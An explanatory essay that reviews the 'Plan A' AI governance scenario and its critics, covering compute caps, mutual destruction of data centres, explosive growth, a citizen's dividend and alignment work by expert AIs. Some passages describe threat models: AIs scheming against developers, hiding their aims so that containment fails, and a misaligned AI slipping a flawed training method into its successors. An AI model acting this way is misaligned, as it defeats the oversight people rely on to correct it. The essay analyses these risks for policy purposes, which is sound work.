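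A commenter on thezvi's post about Plan A finds it reassuring that sudden design breakthroughs that need far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, but would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort to find them under Plan A. There is reason to expect it, because total research transparency lets in many more researchers, compute grows 100-fold in three years, and by the mid-2030s there are vast numbers of AIs as good as any human scientist. The past rate of breakthroughs is a poor guide to what these researchers and AIs would find.

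### Governments may not agree on what to ban

If the plan relies mainly on regulation, the Consortium must regulate well. One critic of the plan imagines how a ban might go. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use. Some academics notice that the AI also seems smarter, and suspect that the paper leaves out important details. The American AI safety agency has 200 staff, already busy with complaints about bias in a European model and about an ocean data centre that is harming fish. By the time the agency raises the matter with the Indian regulator, two American companies appear to have copied the method.

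A month later, tests suggest that AIs trained this way may be somewhat more inclined to scheme against their developers. The agency asks the president to press other leaders for a ban. But the president is busy with a war in the Middle East, and getting a ban would mean threatening serious consequences over a slight rise in a test score. The critic thinks that governments could not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way, and that the countries most willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage.

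Halving the pace of algorithmic progress would be far from enough. If algorithms would otherwise become three times as efficient each year, then at half that pace, measured in orders of magnitude, they would still improve about 1.7-fold a year, or 243-fold in ten years. From 2034 onwards, better algorithms would contribute about as much as new chips, and the Consortium would have failed to make compute the main source of progress.

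The story is persuasive partly because every step in it is so ordinary, but it assumes that companies may use a method until governments agree to ban it. If companies had to wait for approval, the slow officials and distracted president would delay the dangerous method instead of the ban. They would also delay harmless methods, and a Consortium that approved very little would come close to Plan S. The critic grants that good AI assistants might also speed up the agency's work, but doubts that they would fix its dysfunction.

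The critic would rather have governments dismantle the chip factories, because officials are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. An author answered that this might be at least as good as Plan A, though it would make hidden chips more valuable.

### Stopping at the level of top experts

In the mid-2030s, the Consortium stops raising the limit once it reaches top-expert-dominating AI. The AI Futures Project's default forecast is that, without this stop, superintelligence would follow only about two months later.

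The forecast is so short because AIs this capable could do every part of AI research, and each improvement would make them better at finding the next. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking 100 times as fast as people, so each could do about seventeen years of thinking in two months. Their experiments would speed up much less because they would still have to wait for the chips, but two months of experiments designed by a billion expert researchers could still produce a lot of progress.

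Nobody has seen an AI pass this point, so the forecast comes from a model, and the team's models have changed a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, and in 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. But the case for stopping doesn't depend on the exact length of the gap. Kokotajlo thinks aligning a superintelligence would probably take more than a year even with help from expert AIs, so a gap of twelve months would also be too short.

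A short gap does make it important to stop in the right place, which may be difficult because AIs don't improve evenly. An AI counts as top-expert-dominating only when its weakest skill has caught up with the best humans, and by then its strongest skills could be far beyond them. If one of those were AI research or hacking, the AI might be too dangerous before it officially reached the limit. The Consortium could deal with this by capping the most dangerous skills separately. That would fit Kokotajlo's view that the world would be much better off if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last.

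Some readers would stop much sooner. One wants to halt general progress as soon as possible and spend the next 50 to 100 years putting the AI of 2026 to use. Kokotajlo thinks today's AI could transform the world about as much as the internet did over 20 years, so people would still see enormous changes. Plan A continues development past that point because its authors want expert AIs to work on alignment during the stop.

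### Whether expert AIs would stay at the limit

One commenter finds it hard to take seriously a scenario with millions of human-level AIs and fully public algorithms in which people can still choose, ten years later, whether to hand over power. An author replied that the scenario assumes companies can contain AIs up to about the level of top experts, even if some are misaligned, and that researchers would then solve alignment within a couple of years. If alignment took longer, the stop would last longer, and if containment failed at a lower level, governments would have to stop there instead.

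The commenter was not convinced, and suspected that the chance for reliable containment had passed when OpenAI released its o-series models, which reason at length before answering. The author's answer is reasonable as a policy, but it requires people to notice that containment is failing while they can still act, which would be hard if the AIs were hiding their aims. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A happens.

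Even if containment works and the AIs follow instructions, many people would still want them to invent better AI. The rules make this difficult, because an AI in an inference data centre cannot train a new model, and on the research campuses everyone can see what each training run is for. But an expert AI could still think about how to build superintelligence and write down its ideas for any customer who asked. Most of these ideas would need large experiments to test, so they would accumulate untested while the stop kept AIs from becoming more capable.

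The line between permitted and forbidden research would be hardest to draw on the campuses. Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs could solve alignment in a few years. AIs that capable could also work out how to build superintelligence, and the authors forecast that they would need only two months if nobody stopped them. Inspectors would have to let them run enough experiments to solve alignment but not enough to work out how to build superintelligence, even though progress on alignment will probably produce better algorithms.

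## Keeping the deal from collapsing into a faster race

By the mid-2030s, the companies in the scenario have everything they need to build superintelligence quickly. They hold back only because the Consortium has set a limit that inspectors enforce. If the deal ended, the race would start again with far more compute than in 2029.

Plan A's *Executive summary* lists many ways the deal could fail besides secret projects. It names a dangerous AI design that gets past every safeguard as the biggest worry. AIs might also manipulate voters and officials, or the treaty might dissolve before researchers have solved alignment. Plan A usually answers that the present race is worse in the same respect. It also argues that a world war after the plan would be no worse than any other war fought with advanced AI. That seems right only if the extra chips are gone by the time the fighting starts, so the plan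 needs a way to get rid of them.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

Under mutually assured compute destruction, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China builds its own in Canada, on the US border. They choose these countries because neither could defend its sites there against the other. Both host countries receive payments, jobs and a share in the AI economy. If the deal dissolves, Plan A predicts that American and Canadian forces would immediately move in on the Chinese data centres, and that China would destroy its own chips to keep them from the United States. In Mongolia, China would move in and the United States would destroy its chips.

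Each country's chips also need the other's continuing permission to run. According to Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, American chips run only while they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need the same from America. China could therefore shut down the American chips by stopping the messages, without firing a missile.

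Each country also keeps some chips in storage, where its rival cannot destroy them. If a government lost every data centre, this reserve would leave it with about as much compute as it had in 2029, before the deal.

The arrangement is meant to deter cheating, since a government that broke the rules would lose nearly all its chips. It also makes progress partly reversible. If the Consortium approved an AI that turned out to be dangerous, governments could destroy the hardware it ran on and start again with their reserve chips. But they could not destroy what researchers had learned. If algorithms had become 100 times as efficient since 2029, each reserve chip could do work that would have taken 100 chips then.

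Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a similar form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. thezvi calls Plan A's arrangement a version of this idea. The main difference is that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on AI projects already being fairly easy to sabotage, while Plan A has governments make their data centres vulnerable on purpose.

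### Whether Canada and Mongolia would agree

Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and overlooks the fact that they are sovereign countries. Kyle Corbitt, whom thezvi quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in 2030, especially if Canada was chosen because America could easily attack the data centres there. thezvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem, as long as the host countries earn enough.

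Mongolia's government wants foreign data centres. *Can Mongolia Support a 100MW AI Data Center?* (Ritz, 2026) discusses a draft law that would forbid Mongolian authorities to inspect, seize or suspend them, except where an international agreement allows it. Plan A would need such an agreement so that Chinese inspectors could get in. The draft also promises at least three independent internet gateways and talks with neighbouring countries to protect data crossing their territory. Mongolia's effort to become a safe place for data centres conflicts with Plan A, which needs them to be somewhere unsafe.

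The amount of electricity is a problem too. Ritz tried to work out whether Mongolia could support a single 100-megawatt data centre, without reaching a clear answer. The American cap for 2032 is the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, and an H100 draws about 700 watts. Even if chips became ten times as efficient, that much computing power would need 350 gigawatts, or 3,500 times as much as the data centre Ritz was considering.

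### A year's progress in a day

Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to wooden buildings going up in a city with a fire outside its gates. In his account, the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033, which is two tenfold increases, so an explosion that year would be 25 times faster (5²). Davidson expects another 100-fold increase by 2040, which would make it 625 times faster (5⁴). An explosion that would have taken a year without this growth in compute would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

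Larsen's figure is slightly different. He estimates that a tenth of the compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with a range of 3.5 to 8. If the same rule also works for increases, ten times the compute would make it about six times faster.

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase | A year becomes, after 100-fold growth | A year becomes, after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
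| 3.5 times (low end of Larsen's range) | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times (Davidson's figure) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times (Larsen's best guess) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times (high end of Larsen's range) | 6 days | 2 hours |

Davidson reaches 10,000-fold by counting 2033 as a fourth year of fast growth. If compute grew only 3,000-fold by 2040, his rule would still turn a year into little more than a day.

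One commenter rejected these numbers because research needs more than compute. If an experiment takes a week to run, extra chips won't shorten it. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of 14 hours, and nobody has tested the rule over anything like a 10,000-fold increase. But Davidson's argument would still hold if such delays made the explosion ten times slower than he calculates, because it would take only about six days in 2040.

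His starting point of a year may also be too long. By the late 2030s the AIs are already as good as top experts, and in the AI Futures Project's default forecast, superintelligence arrives only about two months after AIs reach that level, even with the compute of 2030.

A government that broke the deal could move even faster by adopting, almost immediately, every published algorithm that the Consortium had banned. The number of potential cheaters also grows during the 2030s, as more companies and countries acquire enough chips and knowledge for a fast intelligence explosion of their own. Each might be tempted to go first out of fear that another will.

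A failed deal that speeds up the race matters more if the ordinary race is less dangerous. As Davidson points out on Forethought, somebody who thinks the ordinary race is 99% likely to cause human extinction has little to lose from a faster one, while somebody who puts the risk at 10%, because they expect a shortage of compute to prevent a fast intelligence explosion, has much more to lose.

The AI Futures Project estimates a 48% chance that the deal will collapse or be seriously impaired. Suppose that estimate is right and every such failure starts a fast race. If the optimist thinks a fast race is 50% likely to end in extinction, Plan A carries a 24% risk (0.48 × 0.5), even if it is perfectly safe whenever the deal holds. That is more than twice the 10% risk the optimist sees without Plan A. For the pessimist, the same calculation gives a risk of at most 48%, compared with 99% without Plan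 A. So the people least worried about AI today have the most reason to ask whether compute destruction would work.

### Noticing a violation in time

If an intelligence explosion takes a year, an inspector who discovers a secret training run after a week has lost about 2% of the available time. If it takes a few days, the inspector is too late. Even catching it halfway through might not be enough, because the cheating government could already have moved its new model's weights and the ideas behind it somewhere safe. It would then start the next race well ahead, even after losing its data centres.

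The limit on data leaving the research campuses would slow the theft of weights but not of ideas. A government that had secretly bypassed the inspectors' equipment might also bypass the limit.

The cheat could also have millions of expert AIs look for weaknesses in the inspectors' equipment. Davidson proposes that all AIs have safeguards against doing this, but admits that would be tricky because the people improving the equipment also need AIs to look for its weaknesses.

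A reader replied on Forethought that good enough verification of compute would solve most of the problems Davidson raises. It would solve this one, but the equipment would have to be extremely fast and almost never wrong. A single false alarm could make both countries lose their data centres, and a 1% chance of a false alarm each year means about a 10% chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

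### Stopping the chips in time

Withholding the "continue" messages would be the quickest response. It might also be the best one when a government is unsure whether anything is wrong, because the government could stop the rival's chips for a day, let inspectors investigate, and restart the chips if they found no problem. The rival would probably retaliate in kind, but idling both economies would be much better than ruining them.

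But a government planning to cheat would expect this and might have secretly disabled the mechanism. Its rival would then have to destroy the data centres by force. Davidson worries that the cheating government could disrupt the attacking forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. He suggests banning each country's military from the area around its own data centres and from anywhere near the country that hosts them.

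The attack would also have to destroy almost all the chips. By 2040 there are about 10,000 times as many as before the deal, so if 1% survived, the world would still have 100 times its earlier stock. By Davidson's rule, an explosion that used all the surviving chips would run 25 times as fast as one in 2029.

Other countries make it harder to keep the deal from collapsing. By 2040 they have 45% of the world's compute, more than either the United States or China. Suppose Europe has caught up with the leaders and puts some of its data centres within America's reach and some within China's. America would then need China's help to stop a European project, and could not stop one if China and Europe cheated together.

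### Whether a government would go through with it

Davidson worries most that governments would be able to destroy the data centres and choose not to.

The deal in Plan A works only if each side is prepared to attack the other for cheating and accept the consequences. The comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that neither would be. The United States does not launch a nuclear attack on Russia because Russia would launch one in return. By the same reasoning, China would not destroy American data centres, even if America had cheated, because America would destroy China's. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear war would therefore protect a government that broke the deal.

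If America breaks the deal in 2040 and China responds as planned, both countries lose their data centres, and China's companies and citizens feel the loss immediately. China's position relative to America also worsens. The table shows why, using the shares of compute that Davidson gives and setting the world's stock before the deal at 100 chips.

| | Before the deal | 2040, with the deal working | After both sides destroy the data centres |
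|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 350,000 | 80 |
| China | 8 | 200,000 | 8 |
| Other countries | 12 | 450,000 | 12 |
| US chips for each Chinese chip | 10 | 1.75 | 10 |

Destruction leaves only the reserves, which returns America's advantage over China from 1.75 to 1 to the old 10 to 1. America regains this advantage whether it is punished for cheating or punishes China for it, and if America cheated, it may also have saved the work it did while cheating. The threat of destruction is therefore much more believable from America than from China, although the deal needs both threats to work.

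China would still have one strong reason to act. Davidson describes the alternative as a race in which both countries keep their chips, but China could hardly win that race if America were hours from superintelligence. Destroying the data centres would slow the explosion closer to its old pace and give China time to negotiate. But Chinese leaders would have to conclude within hours that America was cheating and that the explosion would be that fast.

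They would also have to give up far more than data centres. If the cheat's chip factories survived, it could quickly replace its chips, and if its robots survived, it could quickly rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special economic zones that the rival can also destroy. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects vastly greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

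In the scenario's version, the rival first tries to capture the data centres, and the owner destroys them to prevent it. This gives China a more selfish reason to act, since it might gain some American chips. But a government on the verge of superintelligence would probably rather defend its data centres for another day than destroy them. If capture looked easy, a government might also be tempted to try it even when nobody had cheated.

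Davidson suggests a possible fix. As the stock of chips grows, governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres whenever they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. A government that cheated could then no longer hope that its rival would hesitate. But governments would be trusting AI with an enormous act of destruction years before the handoff, and nobody could stop a strike triggered by a false alarm.

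### Improving software first

Davidson's alternative is the opposite of Plan A. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and companies would slowly improve their AIs through better algorithms. If the deal broke down, the racers would have better algorithms than in 2029 but no huge stock of new chips to run them on.

Plan A favors more hardware partly because large models of today's kind reason in words that people can read. Davidson calls this advantage "a big deal", but replies that someone will eventually have to align AIs that reason in neuralese, which people can't read, because otherwise the ban on such methods would have to last forever. Plan A leaves this work to trusted AIs after the handoff. Under his alternative, researchers would start earlier, with help from less capable AIs, and would find it easier to slow down or stop if something went wrong.

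Theft is harder to deal with. Suppose better algorithms had to replace all of the 10,000-fold growth in compute. The AI Futures Project guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress leaks when companies publish their research, which would make a covert project about 480 times as efficient (10^(0.67 × 4)). Its 500,000 chips could then do as much as 240 million chips in 2029, more than the world had that year. If governments confined the researchers and only 14% leaked, the project's efficiency would rise less than fourfold. A deal that put software first would probably have to give up much of the openness that Plan A relies on to catch mistakes.

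Davidson thinks companies could reduce the leak without going that far by improving their security and favouring algorithms that work only with enormous numbers of chips. They could also design their chips and software for each other, so that stolen software would run very inefficiently on a covert project's hardware.

A reader on Forethought also objected that software is harder to govern than chips and less predictable, since somebody might discover how to build an AI that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning as it works.

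Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but would start with software because it is easier to change course from there. If researchers found that they couldn't trust AIs that reason in neuralese, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take a while. If governments started with hardware and then lost confidence in compute destruction, they would have to demolish extremely valuable data centres and factories. This is a good argument about chips, but algorithms are even harder to get rid of, so Davidson's plan would leave the world with fewer machines but with dangerous knowledge that nobody could destroy.

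Limiting chips may make sense even to people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is close. One commenter thinks current methods learn new skills too slowly to cause one, but worries that somebody will find a better method at an unpredictable time. The more chips there are when that happens, the more dangerous the discovery will be.

Davidson's ban on new chips would be hard to introduce, though, because it would stop one of the world's fastest-growing industries. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Plan A would instead let it grow about fivefold a year at first, so chipmakers would do even better than they do now.

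Larsen takes the criticism seriously and suggests that somebody write a version of Plan A that limits AI mainly by limiting compute, which he says would be easier to enforce than the published plan. He would also like to see a scenario where countries limit their chips under something like an arms reduction treaty. In a supplement that the *Executive summary* describes, he says that building so many data centres is a good idea only if rapid growth brings large benefits and both verification and compute destruction are reliable. By that standard, governments should not begin the build-up until they have good answers to Davidson's doubts about compute destruction.

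### If the deal fails, China is stronger

Davidson's other big worry is that Plan A helps China catch up. Before the deal, America has ten times China's compute and better algorithms. By 2040 it has less than twice China's compute, and everyone has read the same research. If the race then restarted and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would be much more likely to win than it is today.

Destroying them would restore America's tenfold advantage in chips. But China would keep the algorithms and probably the knowledge of how to make the best chips. Davidson thinks China's industrial strength could then make it dominant. He thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably put the whole world under a single dictator.

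He does not think this is reason enough to reject Plan A, because he expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it increases the chance of a Chinese victory. Kokotajlo also warns that an American winner could become a dictator, which makes the present race a less attractive alternative.

Davidson would like versions of the plan that better preserve the current balance between the two countries. Such changes would make the deal less attractive to China, which signs in the scenario mainly to escape that balance, and could make the deal harder to enforce. A larger Chinese reserve, for example, would make China more willing to punish American cheating but also stronger in the race that followed.

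## The economy during the slowdown

In Plan A, governments limit how smart AIs become but let companies make more of them, so the economy grows faster during the slowdown than any country's ever has. According to the scenario, people in 2031 would rank their own time "dead last" among periods of history by how much it felt like a slowdown.

### Where the growth comes from

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours to think of the AIs as a second population of workers. An AI as good as a top expert does a person's work faster and more cheaply. At first these workers can take only desk jobs, but once factories mass-produce robots, they can do physical work too. The human population grows by a few per cent a year at most, while the AI population grows as fast as factories can produce chips and robots, so it might double once or twice a year.

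AIs and robots make little difference for a while because there are so few of them. Suppose they initially do the work of one person for every hundred human workers, and their number doubles every year.

| Years since the start | AI workers for every 100 people | Growth of the combined workforce in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 7% |
| 6 | 64 | 39% |
| 9 | 512 | 84% |

Once AIs greatly outnumber people, the total workforce grows almost as fast as the number of AIs, and so does the economy if output keeps pace with the workforce. In the scenario, economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. For comparison, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

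Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes a passage that puts the scenario's AI workforce at 60 million agents, running continuously at 20 times human speed. They do as much thinking as 1.2 billion people working without a break. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the agents are equivalent to roughly 5 billion employees, more than the world has today.

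By 2036–37, 8% of Americans have paid work. If that share includes people of all ages, about 27 million people have jobs, down from roughly 160 million in 2026. Kokotajlo expects the other 92% to be much better off materially. Goods are cheap, and people can move into new apartment buildings that robots have recently built. He is less sure about everything else, and expects living through this period to be "very bewildering and scary".

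### Why governments cap growth

The governments in the scenario eventually limit economic growth to about one doubling a year because they decide the economy is growing too fast, and partly because they worry about each other. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. America's economy then becomes 2.5 times as large each year while China's doubles, so America gains 25% on China every year. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's is about nine times what it was at the start (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). At ordinary rates, a country that grows by 3% a year gains only about 10% in a decade on one that grows by 2%.

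Plan A limits the machines that produce economic growth, because a government cannot easily order an economy to grow by exactly 100%. Each country has a cap on its chips and robots, and companies need tradable permits to run them. If a car factory could earn $50,000 a year from one more robot and a warehouse could earn only $20,000, the factory would outbid the warehouse for the permit. The government controls the total number of machines without having to decide which companies should get them, and it collects the permit fees.

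Inspectors already count the chips, so the permits add little to their work. But the permits limit growth only approximately. If companies found ways to get twice as much work from each chip, output could rise much faster than the number of permits, and the governments would have to issue fewer. A shared cap also does not help a country that cannot grow fast enough to reach it.

### Special economic zones and defence

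Rapid growth creates another danger, since people could use the same technology that cures cancer to make a biological weapon. The participating countries therefore confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones, and they all monitor these zones. Alexander adds that this prevents a 200-storey "nano-assembly plant" from being built near people's homes.

Zones suit factories and laboratories better than the rest of the economy. An AI accountant can work for a customer anywhere, and the new apartment buildings have to be where people want to live. Either some robots must leave the zones, or the zones must grow to include many ordinary towns.

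The governments also spend part of their new wealth on defence against terrorists who use AI. Vitalik Buterin, whom thezvi quotes, has long argued for investments of this kind, including secure computer hardware, protection against pandemics and more secure food supplies. The United States devotes only a small fraction of its growth to defence, but this would still pay for a lot, since after three doublings 1% of the economy equals 8% of its original size.

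Kokotajlo thinks money may not be enough to stop a biological attack, because offence may beat defence in biology. He also wants AIs to refuse dangerous requests, and he admits that his answer to terrorism is less satisfying than his answers to the other problems. He ranks terrorism last of the five big dangers Plan A is meant to address.

### The citizen's dividend

Most Americans in the scenario live on a citizen's dividend, a regular government payment to every adult. According to the passage Webull quotes, most of the permit fees fund it. Plan A pegs the payment to compute because the prices of most other things are collapsing, so a fixed dollar amount would soon mean very little.

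Alexander reports that the dividend rises 64-fold in two years, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Under the growth cap, the economy can at most quadruple in two years. Pegging the dividend to compute does not explain the increase either, because from 2034 compute also at most quadruples in two years, and perhaps grows only 1.6-fold.

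Rising permit prices could explain some of the dividend's 64-fold increase between 2033 and 2035. Permits would be cheap if companies in 2033 wanted only slightly more chips and robots than the cap allowed, and expensive once they wanted far more, so the government's income could rise much faster than the number of permits. But the government cannot hand out more than the economy produces. Output rises only fourfold over the same period, so the dividend's share of output must rise 16-fold. Even if the dividend took up the whole economy in 2035, leaving nothing to build the next year's factories, it could have been no more than about 6% of output in 2033.

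The adjustment for falling prices matters more. Alexander says all the amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation, so $1.6 million is the payment's value at earlier prices, not the number of dollars paid. For example, if the cash payment rose fourfold, from $25,000 to $100,000, while prices fell to a sixteenth of what they were, the $100,000 would buy what $1.6 million used to buy.

Prices would have to fall by 75% a year for this to happen. Some prices already fall faster. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Rents would probably fall much more slowly, because robots can build apartments but can't add land in the middle of a popular city.

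The adjustment also raises the question of how the dividend can outpace the economy, since economists normally correct growth figures for price changes too. If the economy doubles every year, that figure already includes the benefit of cheaper goods. The dividend can grow faster only if the two figures use different measures of prices. This is possible because GDP statistics keep updating the mix of goods they cover, so something that becomes almost free soon counts for very little. The price of a fixed list of things people buy today could fall much faster than prices across the economy as a whole.

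Household income would also rise by less than the dividend. Someone who earned $75,000 in 2033 and received a $25,000 dividend would have an income of $100,000. If they lost their job and lived on a dividend of $1.6 million in 2035, their income would be 16 times as high, which is still four times what capped growth seems to allow.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote that gives a lower figure, with both the world economy and the average person's real wealth growing about 200-fold during the 2030s. That averages 70% a year, well under the cap.

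Webull also gives different amounts for the dividend, starting at $45,000 in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035. That is a 22-fold increase in three years, but the capped economy could grow at most eightfold in that time. Both accounts describe a payment that starts near a modest wage and soon becomes enormous, but the exact amounts for 2035 are not reliable.

### Whether people could rely on it

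People who live on a dividend depend on whoever pays it. Kokotajlo worries that governments will have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* points out that nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose work has little market value, especially the elderly, and that this could continue. It also acknowledges why people might want a stronger guarantee.

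In a democracy, the 92% without jobs could easily outvote anyone who tried to stop the payments. If elections stopped mattering, they would have much less protection, because people without jobs cannot strike and a government with robots would not need their taxes. The dividend gives them an income, but it relies on other parts of Plan A, such as research transparency, to keep political power from becoming concentrated.

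### AI forecasters and political support

Voters have to support the deal throughout the slowdown. Alexander calls AI forecasters the AI Futures Project's "excuse" for assuming this support. In the scenario, today's forecasting tools develop into a wide range of AI advisers that voters, politicians and journalists consult about a policy's likely effects. The project hopes that trustworthy advisers could convince people that a recommended policy would go well, and that the alternative was mass poverty or rule by a few technology owners.

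Such advisers could earn trust by getting ordinary predictions right. A senator who wanted to issue more robot permits might ask five of them how many jobs the change would eliminate within a year. A year later, everyone could see which had come closest, and after thousands of such questions the public would have a good idea which advisers to believe.

Advice about the deal itself would be harder to check. If an AI adviser predicts that leaving the deal would lead to a dictatorship and the country stays in, nobody finds out whether the adviser was right. A good record of predicting next year's unemployment is only weak evidence that an adviser is right about such a question. The advisers would also influence elections years before researchers had solved alignment. Kokotajlo warns that a subtle bias in chatbots could swing an election without anyone noticing. Plan A relies on competing suppliers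 and public training records to prevent this.

Better forecasts may also fail to keep a political coalition together. Kokotajlo expects the political factions of 2026 to be "totally destroyed and rebuilt" by 2037, with new ideologies that respond to ideas the AIs have discovered. By then, the people who supported the deal in 2029 might belong to parties with other priorities.

### The slow-diffusion objection

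Many economists think none of this growth will arrive so soon. Ben Moll and Alex Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable expectation, and note that even this would be massive.

Other estimates are also far below Plan A's. The research organisation RAND estimated that AI able to replace every worker would add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, compared with AI that only assists people. RAND treats this figure as an upper bound. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet, at odds of about four to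 one against, that American output per person will rise by at least 15% in any single year by the end of 2033. Growth in Plan A is more than five times that fast by then.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on productivity and employment were small. This is weak evidence about the 2030s, because the AIs of 2026 cannot replace most workers. RAND's estimate challenges Plan A more, because it assumes AIs can replace most workers.

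A reader of thezvi who helps companies adopt AI says that before a hospital lets an AI make decisions, for example, somebody has to settle who is liable for its mistakes, get it through procurement and teach it what the staff know but have never written down. The reader doubts that greater intelligence would remove such obstacles to adoption, since they depend on trust and law. New companies that used AI from the start could replace the old ones, but that has historically taken decades.

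Factories take time to build, even with willing customers. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* models an economy in which AIs and robots have replaced all human workers but use today's production techniques. The sectors that make machines and other capital goods are only a small part of the American economy, so they have to expand before everything else can. Energy production could double within about four years, or 19% growth a year, and then double again in about half that time, or 41% a year.

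This supports Plan A's claim that growth could eventually become explosive, but not its timing. The AIs in the scenario reach the level of top experts only in the mid-2030s, after growth has reached 85%. If the first doubling took four years from then, the economy would not approach Plan A's growth rates until around 2040. Advanced AI might invent much faster ways of building things, which the model leaves out, but to fit Plan A's timing it would have to do so before it matched the best human engineers at everything.

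### Whether the plan needs the growth

Richard Ngo raised the slow-diffusion objection in his critique of Plan A. The journalist Shakeel Hashim replied that it does not affect the recommendations much, and thezvi agrees, despite thinking Plan A is too optimistic about the economy.

Plan A is right that the main reason to slow down is the possibility of an intelligence explosion. This would happen inside AI companies, where AIs would improve their own successors without needing approval from outside institutions such as hospitals. Superintelligence could therefore arrive while most firms were still debating liability for using AI. Inspectors would need to find the chips and enforce the capability limit whether the economy was growing by 5% or 85%.

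Slower growth would make parts of the plan easier. Governments might not need a growth cap, fewer people would lose their jobs, and countries would have less to lose if they had to destroy their data centres and factories after the deal failed.

But much of the deal's political support also depends on the growth. Buteau argues in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the dividend is part of how Plan A governs, and that the deal would lose its political support if the public suffered the disruption while a few firms took the gains. Paying every American adult $25,000 in 2026 would cost about $6.7 trillion, nearly as much as total federal spending. At 5% growth, the economy would be only about 40% larger by 2033, so even the first dividend would require very high taxes. The government could pay less if most people kept their jobs. The hardest case would be if AIs replaced office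 workers quickly while factories and housing grew slowly, because millions of people would need support before there was much new wealth to share.

Slow diffusion would also weaken the case for choosing Plan A over a shutdown, because that case rests partly on the benefits people would get from AI during the deal. If those benefits were small until the late 2030s, voters would have less reason to prefer continuing to build better AI, which is riskier. They might also have less reason to support any slowdown. The scenario relies on AI dominating the 2028 election, and people are less likely to vote on a technology that has barely changed their working lives.

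## Solving alignment and handing over authority in 2040

The AIs that take over most paid work in the mid-2030s also take over alignment research. The second pause is meant to give them time to finish that research before anyone builds stronger AIs.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. A billion expert AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking every year. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander talks of putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment, which these AIs could do in less than a year. But they would still have to wait for experiments, and people would have to understand the results well enough to act on them. If 100,000 human researchers divided up the checking, each would have to check a million researcher-years of work every year.

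AI also speeds up safety research less than it does capabilities research, partly because safety work is harder to check. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* unofficially summarizes notes that Greenblatt and Larsen wrote for Plan C and call a very rough draft. In one estimate, Greenblatt assumes that if AIs make capabilities research 15 times as fast, they make safety research only about five times as fast (15^0.6 ≈ 5). Capabilities stay fixed during the stop, so safety research can catch up instead of falling further behind, as it would in a race.

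Safe methods may also be less efficient. Kokotajlo compares this to paying for seat belts and airbags, and gives the example of AIs that reason in neuralese and are five times as efficient as AIs that reason in words. A company in a race could hardly turn down that gain. In the early 2030s of the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year, so staying with AIs that reason in words would set a company back by about a year.

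### Whether to trust the researchers

The AIs doing the research may be misaligned. A misaligned AI could recommend a training method with a hidden flaw so that its successors would share its goals, and people might adopt the method because they had asked for help with a problem they couldn't solve. Alexander calls this "a sort of bootstraps problem".

He thinks the AIs might be safe enough anyway. Today's AIs are slightly misaligned but still do useful work, and he expects the problem to get worse gradually as AIs act more independently and become better at scheming. It may have only partly developed by the time AIs reach expert level. Plan A doesn't rely on this, and until researchers can trust the AIs, safety depends on containing them and monitoring what they do.

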